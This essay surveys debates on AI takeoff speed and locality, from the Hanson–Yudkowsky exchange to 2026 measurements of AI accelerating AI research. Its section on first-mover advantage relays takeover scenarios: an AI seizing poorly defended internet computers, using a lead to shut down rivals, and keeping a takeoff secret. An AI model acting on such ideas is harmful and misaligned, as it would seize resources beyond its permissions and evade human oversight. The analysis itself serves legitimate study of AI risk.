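In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate how likely explosive growth is. They define it as growth of at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. If AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

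Besiroglu starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can build a second copy of every factory and produce twice as much. It also has twice as many researchers, and both sets of factories can use all their discoveries, so output more than doubles. This is a modern form of Kremer's loop, but the number of AI workers can grow as fast as investors pay for chips, while human populations can't grow by more than a few percent a year.

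Clancy replied with a model of innovation by three other economists. In the model, each new technology requires many different tasks, and researchers can't skip any of them. Suppose discoveries get harder, so each task takes 1% more labor every year. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who used to do them can help with the rest, and the two effects cancel out. Machines then do more of the work every year while growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the United States throughout the 20th century. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

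Besiroglu thinks automation will become much faster. As machines make some kinds of work cheap, the work that only people can do becomes relatively expensive, so investors have more reason to automate it. Clancy pointed out that investors have always had this incentive, and growth still didn't accelerate. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required costly changes elsewhere, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He also thinks that a few hard-to-automate tasks would delay explosive growth without preventing it, and that growth would jump once machines could do them.

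Clancy's and Besiroglu's models hardly differ. Clancy accepts that full automation could make growth explode, and Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth most likely needs accelerating or complete automation. They disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and we can't settle that from the history of growth.

Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, cofounders of the automation company Mechanize, developed the economy-wide view in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They expect AI to make the economy double every year or two but consider an intelligence explosion implausible. They compare the phrase to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. They expect smarter AI to be one of many such changes, and think each sector will have to adapt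 before the whole economy speeds up.

One weakness of this analogy is that more horsepower gave engineers very little direct help in designing the next engine, whereas more intelligence does help in designing the next AI. AI research might therefore accelerate well before the rest of the economy adapts. The analogy works better as a warning that a brilliant machine in a laboratory doesn't by itself produce more houses, medicines or power stations.

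### The global brain

Social accounts of the Singularity focus less on output and more on organization. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin introduced the term "metasystem transition" in the 1970s for the moment when separate systems join under a new level of control. Single cells became multicellular animals this way, and solitary animals formed societies. Sandberg explains that the new control level is crude at first and mainly coordinates the parts. Later the parts specialize and come to depend on the whole. If humanity made such a transition, it might become a kind of superorganism.

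This analogy with biology gives no dates or growth rates. Sandberg notes that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the parts behave. He also asks whether similar conditions would always lead to similar forms of organization.

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, added that competition for limited resources favors technologies that do more with less, so goods, energy and information travel farther at lower cost. People also coordinate by changing a shared environment, which Heylighen calls stigmergy. Ants do this by leaving scent trails for other ants to follow, and people do it by correcting an online encyclopedia. When one person adds a solution to the shared environment, others can use it to find further solutions, some of which improve the shared environment itself.

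Heylighen compares this to a model of population growth by Andrey Korotayev, in which technology determines how many people the Earth can support:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N and dT/dt = cNT

Here N is population, T is technology, and a, b and c are constants. If the population stays close to its limit, bT, technology grows at a rate proportional to T² and becomes infinite in finite time, as in Kremer's model. Heylighen attributes the slowdown in population growth since the 1970s to a switch to having fewer children and investing more in each, which he thinks lets technology keep accelerating.

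From these trends he forecasts a global superorganism relatively soon. The equations show how shared knowledge could speed up progress, but they contain nothing that would make billions of people act as one organism. Wikipedia and world trade both coordinate millions of people who still disagree about many things.

### AI services and societies of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for a distributed kind of superintelligence. AI research consists of tasks such as preparing data, designing models and testing them. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, and each improved tool helps them build others. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can together do any task people want, including developing new services.

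In an economy-wide process, the self-improvement loop runs through a whole industry. A service that designs chips might help another that trains models, though neither rewrites itself or has any goal beyond its current job. Drexler argues that people could have superhuman ability in every field without building a single agent that has all those abilities. He offers a qualitative model of how engineers could organize AI this way and predicts that it would be the natural way to do it.

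In 2008, Yudkowsky had criticized a similar idea, that of many specialized AIs trading with each other, which he took to be Hanson's view. In their collected debate, he argued that a human skill draws on many parts of the mind at once. A machine could win at chess without those parts, but one that did biological research as people do could also learn many other jobs. Expecting it to do only biology, he argued, would be like expecting a global economy to make toasters but not light bulbs.

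Language models have partly proved him right, since a single model can translate, write programs and discuss biology. Drexler's separate services look less natural than they did in 2019. But companies run many copies of one model at once and give them different tasks, so general ability hasn't required a single agent that does everything. However, a few companies own the leading models, so this arrangement is less distributed than it looks.

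In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than Drexler and call the idea of one enormous mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", because they regard intelligence as social by nature. Their main evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study with colleagues, they found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate between several points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models did better on hard problems. Training that rewards only correct answers also strengthens the pattern.

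That is evidence about how good reasoning works, but it has little bearing on whether a single mind will be behind the Singularity. All the voices in such a debate come from one model, which one company can own and copy, so a seed AI that argued with itself before each improvement would still be a single self-improving mind.

Evans and colleagues also argue from history that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Language allowed each generation to build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions, so a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. AI continues this sequence, they argue, because language models learn from the written record of human society.

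These are analogies, and the first step in the sequence counts partly against the argument. Evans and colleagues, citing the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. But Dunbar's hypothesis links larger groups to larger brains, so individual brains improved too. Language and institutions fit their case much better, because both transformed what people could do while the human brain changed little.

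They forecast that eight billion people will work with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. They compare this kind of growth to that of a city. The comparison leaves open who would own the agents, and trillions of copies that all served one owner would not be independent.

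### Can old trends predict a new kind of mind?

Yudkowsky's main objection to the economic models is that they rest on trends produced by human brains running at the same speed. In *The Weak Inside View*, one of his posts in the debate with Hanson, he distinguished three ways to predict. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path from its parts before anyone has launched one. When there are many similar cases, as with construction projects that run late, the past record is usually a better guide than a detailed plan. When a new kind of cause appears, people have no precise knowledge of its parts and no similar cases, and Yudkowsky thinks the best they can do is study the cause and draw rough conclusions, such as "things should speed up here".

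This is why he wouldn't extend Moore's law past the point where much faster minds take over from human engineers. The same objection applies to Hanson's 1998 model, in which computers keep getting cheaper at the old rate after machines replace the engineers. Hanson admitted that his fixed rates probably led him to underestimate growth.

Hanson replied that everyone must predict new things with concepts that worked on old ones. Which features matter depends on the question. You need the weight of a hammer's head to predict how hard it will hit, but you need its length and conductivity to judge the danger of waving it around in a thunderstorm. He trusted concepts from growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on many cases. Inventing new concepts is easy, he argued, so people should first test them on familiar problems, just as an astronomer who proposes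 that a new kind of matter fills the empty regions of space should look for some of it nearby.

Yudkowsky answered that understanding a cause can be enough to predict its effect. Someone who knows what hemlock does to nerves and muscles can predict that it will kill Socrates without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky also asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

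In a later post, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that the same history can fit several theories. Moore's law might describe progress over time, the result of growing investment, or the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three fit the past, but their predictions differ once the researchers change.

The history of economic growth has this problem. Roodman fitted a single smooth curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. His estimate corresponds to a returns exponent of about 1.55, and the curve most likely becomes infinite around 2047. Most historical figures lie close to the middle of his model's predicted range. On this view, farming and industry were small deviations from one accelerating trend, not separate modes of growth. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than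 it seems and could surge or collapse.

Recent decades fit neither story well. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post on the blog The Sideways View, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but the next took 20 and the one after that was taking even longer. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages, across many countries and periods. If so, productivity growth is slower than exponential, and its percentage rate tends to fall over time.

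Better statistical methods probably can't show which of these accounts is right. Hanson's series has only 54 data points, and DeLong derived the older output figures from population estimates. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had modeled the series himself said the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add little to an ordinary argument.

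Yudkowsky's objection is therefore convincing against exact forecasts, such as a doubling time of a week or an explosion in 2047. It also weakens his own argument from hominid evolution, because that single history fits more than one theory. But it does little to weaken the basic economic argument that growth would speed up if investors could buy workers as easily as machines.

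## Would the first mover pull away, or would others keep up?

A self-improving AI and an economy that builds on its own discoveries can follow the same growth equation, but Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree about where the gains go. Yudkowsky expects nearly all of them to stay inside one machine, while Hanson expects them to soon reach suppliers, customers and imitators, so that everybody speeds up together. Near the end of their 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

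Hanson said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%, though Yudkowsky did not give that figure himself. Even at his own estimate, Hanson approved of someone preparing for the possibility.

### A company that keeps its tools to itself

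Hanson opened the debate by asking his readers to judge UberTool, his imaginary company with secret self-improving tools, as venture capitalists would. The potential gain was so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what evidence could convince anyone that UberTool had even that small a chance, and why a self-improving AI should need less evidence.

Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be working on something as important as the first animal or human brains. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flow, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't talk that way.

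Hanson's point that good tools need a large community of builders and users applies less clearly to AI, because a program that can run thousands of copies of itself might supply much of that community. It would still lack the customers who find out what works.

Hanson also listed about fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be large when resources are unequal, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It tends to be small when competitors buy from each other, share technical standards, own stakes in each other or can't keep secrets. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, while the winners in farming and industry gained much smaller leads. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

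Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. He thought the most important was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own progress. Another was that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Unlike a good design, which many can use at once, a computer seized by one AI is unavailable to the others.

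### Can differently built minds trade what they know?

Yudkowsky based his case for locality partly on the state of AI in 2008. Nobody could buy a package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new program. A chess programmer could download a database of games, but the program still had to do its own learning. Researchers at conferences presented designs so different that he found it hard to imagine any two of the systems exchanging thoughts directly.

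Yudkowsky expected even two AIs with the same source code to have trouble sharing what they learned. If both see an apple for the first time and each develops its own ideas about it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Code improvements would be just as hard to share, since an AI can change its own routines far more easily than it can adapt the change to a mind with a different design. General insights would be easier to sell. But an AI that could understand and apply them could already do AI research, and he thought a takeoff would probably have started somewhere before there were many such AIs.

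Hanson replied that early variety is normal. Inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before people settled on designs that later seemed obvious. He argued that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they want to write papers, while commercial developers work much harder to match standards. Loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

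Hanson was right about standards. Nearly all leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer, and a better transformer can also help with speech and images. Developers connect language models to vision models without great difficulty. They can even average the internal numbers, or weights, of two models and get a working mixture of both.

But averaging generally works only when both models started from the same partly trained model. Developers can't easily insert a fact learned by one model into another that was trained independently, and they still do a great deal of retraining from scratch. Yudkowsky's barrier between minds therefore exists, but language models can easily get around it by sharing knowledge in ordinary text, which serves as the special language he said separate minds would need.

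A developer can train one model on the answers of another, a method called distillation. By 2023, hobbyists were using text from OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve versions of Meta's much smaller Llama models. The two models can have different designs, and the developer needs access to the other model's answers but not to its code or weights. A laboratory can therefore prevent this kind of copying by keeping its model private.

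Trade among AIs might still leave people behind. Yudkowsky compared humans in such an economy to a country no one can invest in, because a better algorithm can't be installed in a brain.

### Content, architecture and a factor of a million

Hanson then asked what one project would need to know that the others didn't. He distinguished a system's content, its many small and separable features, from its architecture, the few features everything else depends on. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and most developers use common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

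A project would need a series of deep insights to win through architecture. Hanson imagined twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness, which would be just enough for it to find the next. Together they would make the system about a million (2²⁰) times as effective, which he considered "nowhere near enough". He also saw no sign of such a series in AI research, where he found endless rearrangements of a few old ideas.

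A few days later he estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which he equated with sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He reasoned that the world's population is about ten orders of magnitude larger than a single person, and that the AI would start out far less capable than one person.

Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of ordinary progress up to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI could build molecular machinery, and more growth after that. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so the amount Hanson dismissed is the top of Yudkowsky's range.

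Hanson and Yudkowsky were comparing the AI with different groups. An AI that started with the output of one person and improved a millionfold would do the work of a million people. That is very little compared with the output of billions, but about 33 times that of the 30,000 AI researchers J. Storrs Hall described in 2009. Hanson's arithmetic is therefore a strong objection if the AI has to outproduce the world, but a weak one if it only has to outpace the other people working on AI. Yudkowsky still has to explain how a research lead would become power over everything else, and his explanation relied on molecular machinery that nobody has built.

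The two also disagreed about how easily an AI could find improvements. Yudkowsky thought that correcting the obvious flaws and wasted effort of human scientists would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Flaws in human thinking suggest that better minds are possible, but we can't tell from them how hard those minds are to design.

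### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same growth path six months apart and share nothing with each other. The follower always reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, but the ratio of their capabilities can change a great deal, depending on p, the returns exponent in the growth equation. In this example, the leader starts 1.25 times as capable as the follower.

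| Months from now | Ratio if p = ½ | Ratio if p = 1 | Ratio if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 7 |

When p is 1, both projects grow by 25% every six months, so the ratio between them stays the same. When p is ½, their percentage growth slows as they advance, so a six-month lead becomes a smaller relative advantage. After ten years the leader is only 7% ahead.

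When p is 2, capability becomes infinite on paper after 24 months for the leader and 30 months for the follower. Each project's capability is inversely proportional to the time it has left, so after t months the ratio is:

(30 − t)/(24 − t)

For most of the two years, this looks like an ordinary commercial race. By month 23, however, the leader is 24 times as capable as when it started, and the follower is only about 4.3 times as capable.

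If the leader reached a limit to its growth and then waited, the follower would reach the same limit six months later. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the follower or to take something the follower can't take back, such as most of the world's computers.

Yudkowsky said his core argument didn't require a takeoff within a week, and that one lasting two years would do. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. A slower takeoff therefore makes his argument depend more on secrecy.

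### How much copying would keep the others in the race?

If the follower can reproduce whatever the leader was doing a month ago, the lead shrinks from six months to one. With p at 2, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's equals 1 plus the lead divided by the time the leader has left. With six months left, the leader is only 1.17 times as capable as the follower, instead of twice as capable. The ratio still reaches 7, but only five days before the end. Copying with a fixed delay postpones the breakaway and may leave the leader too little time to exploit it, but it still happens in the model.

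Complete sharing does keep the leader's relative lead from growing. If each project's percentage growth depends on everybody's discoveries combined, both projects grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio between them stays at 1.25. Takeoff can then be both fast and global, because the ratio holds even if their total capability explodes.

In 2013 Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of spillover with countries and apes. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. By contrast, genetic improvements in human ancestors didn't spread to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further behind.

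The same report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes two extremes. In the most local takeoff, there are few leading projects, they publish little, and their AIs are too different to exchange improvements. The leader's growth spikes late, so a seven-day lead becomes a large gap in capability, and the leader can then shut down or restrict any rival. In the most global takeoff, many similar AIs trade freely, most of each AI's improvement comes from outside it, and those that fall behind catch up easily.

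Yudkowsky leaned toward the local extreme, mainly because he expected returns on self-improvement so large that other factors would hardly matter. In his deliberately implausible example, a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, and the runner-up almost certainly doesn't find it in the same five seconds. But he had moved some way toward Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and he no longer considered the global scenario "completely unthinkable".

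### Trade or self-improvement?

Whether gains stay local also depends on what a front-runner would want to do with them. Stephen King earns far more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself, and in the global scenario an AI treats its discoveries the same way. By contrast, the AI in the five-second example would refuse a billion dollars for its trick, because it could have everything by keeping the trick secret.

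A simple model illustrates the cases in between. Suppose an AI's capability is the square root of its hardware multiplied by its software. It has to buy hardware with money it earns from outside work, but it writes its own software. It can spend each hour on either the outside work or the software.

At any fixed hardware price, the AI grows fastest if it splits its effort evenly between improving its own software and trading to buy hardware. If it spends nine-tenths of its effort on its software, its growth rate is 40% lower. If it stops trading altogether, its growth becomes linear instead of exponential. An AI that withdrew from the economy to work on itself would soon fall behind one that kept trading.

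So rapid self-improvement leads to a single winner only if it is the AI's fastest way to grow, and in this model a mixture of self-improvement and trade is faster. But if doubling both hardware and software more than doubled the AI's capability, p would be above 1, and growth would accelerate without limit even though the AI spent part of its time earning money.

If investors pay for all the hardware, the AI can spend its whole effort on improving its own software. Leading laboratories are partly in this position, since investors help to pay for their chips. Whether the first mover pulls away then depends on whether the software is for sale. If any company can license the best algorithms, it can assemble a leading AI whenever that is profitable, so a single winner is unlikely. If each laboratory keeps its algorithms secret, the leader's gains can compound.

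### The race in late 2026

No laboratory has publicly pulled away. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of one broad capabilities index, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. But when Epoch graded the two models by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The size of the gap evidently depends on the test, and standard benchmarks may hide differences that matter in practice.

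Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the frontier. The best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Epoch concluded that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models.

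These comparisons cover only models the public can use. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between two companies could be larger or smaller than the one outsiders see. Keeping a model private also protects it from distillation. A laboratory whose AI was improving unusually fast would have the strongest reason to keep it private, so public evidence is least reliable in the case Yudkowsky worried about.

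Computing power is much harder to copy than software. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch's *The finances of AI*. Very few organizations can raise that much, even when researchers publish their ideas freely.

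The gap between countries is also wide. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* adds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

Yet even the richest laboratories depend on other firms. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s. No AI builds its own hardware, and a supplier can also sell to a leader's rivals. Hanson listed this kind of dependence among the factors that keep leads small.

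The evidence suggests that a few companies can keep up with the first mover, but most can't. Ideas and skills spread within months, but only a few companies can afford to use them at the largest scale. Those companies are close enough to each other that none can ignore the rest. Almost everyone else depends on them for the best models or waits for an open version.

### The price of being six months behind

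Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company whose methods are six months out of date would pay about 3.6 times as much as the leader for the same result (the square root of 13). With a three-month lag, it would pay about 1.9 times as much.

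Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Another study found that prices fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23 on a harder one. At these rates, a six-month lag could multiply the cost of the same performance by 1.8 to about 32.

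A factor of 3.6 is a serious handicap for a business, but a rich rival could afford it. Anthropic's spending on computing grows by that much in about 11 months. Money and methods can also substitute for each other. The Horinger site's 14-fold disadvantage in computing power equals roughly a year of falling costs, so a laboratory there could in principle match the larger site if its methods were a year ahead. If its methods were six months behind, its total disadvantage would be about 50-fold.

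The calculation may overstate the follower's disadvantage in one way and understate it in another. Some of the fall in cost probably comes from cheaper chips, which a follower can buy too, so the penalty for outdated methods may be smaller than 3.6. But the estimate applies only to results somebody has already achieved. At the frontier, a follower may be unable to do the task at any price until it makes the same discovery. If a new ability is worth far more in its first six months than later, the price of an old ability is a poor measure of what the lead is worth.

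### Whose predictions held up?

The 2008 debate and its sequels contain many predictions about how AI would develop, besides those about the takeoff itself. Events have now tested several of them.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to capable AI? | Promising | Almost worthless | Language models overtook it without using it |
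| Would brain emulations come before other human-level AI? | Slightly more likely than not | Probably not | Nobody is close to emulating a human brain |
| Would AI designs converge and share improvements? | Yes | Probably not before a takeoff | They converged on the transformer |
| Would progress need vast computing power? | Largely yes | Better algorithms would matter more | Computing for the largest models grew enormously |
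| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Yes | Much less, given the right architecture | Mixed |

Hanson did better on sharing and computing power, the questions closest to locality. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. If he had been right, a small team could have built such a mind without anyone noticing. Instead, the breakthroughs since 2012 have depended on more and more computing power, which is expensive and hard to hide.

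His defenders can answer that running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Researchers in 2008 might also have progressed quickly with today's papers. Perhaps the field needed so much hardware because it was searching for good algorithms by brute force. The rapid fall in costs partly supports this, since the first system to reach a given level is usually far from the most efficient. But this defense makes a weaker claim than he did in 2008.

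The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge depends on which systems count. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to do well without much content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game that hides much of the map from each player, started by learning from human games. Language models, the most general systems, learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

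Readers also disagree about whether progress has come from a few deep insights or from thousands of small ones. The transformer was a simple idea with large consequences, but the engineers who built its successors also made many minor improvements. Neither man defined "insight" precisely enough for anyone to count insights.

A better record on these questions makes Hanson's methods more credible, but it can't settle who was right about a takeoff. The predictions concern a period in which people did most of the research, published much of it and moved between companies. Yudkowsky's argument applies to a later stage, when an AI does most of the work of improving itself. He could be right about that stage even if he was wrong about how the field would reach it.

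If the gap between the leading laboratories grows as their AIs take over more of the research, that would be evidence for his view. But the growth might be hard to recognize at first. In the example with p = 2, the leader's advantage grows only from 1.25 to 1.5 in the first year, and observers could easily attribute that to a good run of product releases.

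## What does AI's growing part in AI research show so far?

AI does not yet do most of the work of improving AI at any company, but Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026. There is now evidence, mostly from the companies themselves, about how much of the self-improvement loop AI can handle and whether that speeds up progress.

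### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with "time horizons". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a large set, mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to each model's results to find its chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

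In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

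Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The recent doublings all came above 30 minutes, which makes them more impressive than many of the earlier ones.

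Models do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own data, with progress speeding up mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which lets companies train models by trial and error.

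Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI can carry out a well-defined piece of research, but weak evidence that it can decide which research is worth doing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task tested. The model might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

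### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic has published two kinds of figures on how much Claude contributes. The first is Claude's share of the code that the company approves for use, which rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In its October securities filing, Anthropic put the share above 90% for September. The second is the amount of code each engineer contributes a day, which is now more than 45 times what it was in 2024, according to the same filing.

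The other figure is an index of how far AI has taken over research and development, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement).

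The share of work at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise, rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

Claude graded its own contribution, so the numbers could be too high. The sharp rise also comes partly from how the index counts tasks. A task that moves from just below level 4 to just above it adds its full weight to the total, so steady improvement across many tasks can look like a sudden jump. But Anthropic weights the categories by staff time, and people spend less time on work that Claude takes over, which could make the index too low.

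### Twice as fast

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR's staff spent months examining Anthropic's internal evidence to find out whether research there had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

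This is close to the measurement Yudkowsky wanted for Intel in 2008, when he asked how much more slowly its engineers would design chips on old computers. At Anthropic, AI speeds up research a lot, but by far less than the 45-fold increase in code. If half of the research process became instantaneous and the other half didn't change, progress would only be twice as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic knows useful things that its rivals don't and is keeping them private, as we would expect if locality were high.

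Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already met it. She adds that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

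### Does each improvement pay for the next?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without additional staff or computing power. This requires the returns exponent p in the growth equation to be above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and trace the effects of one extra point through the feedback loop.

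A one-point gain on the index makes AI research more productive, which leads to more efficient algorithms. Making algorithms about 15% more efficient adds another point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce the next one.

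Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which is too little to sustain the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains. If they were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point.

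But the 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the engineers' fourfold gain would already be enough. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The calculation makes it unlikely that the loop was strongly self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it can't show how close the loop was to that point.

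A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". AI currently helps most with parts of the work that are easy to test, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. Once the program is nearly as efficient as it can be, the parts of the work that AI can't improve limit further progress.

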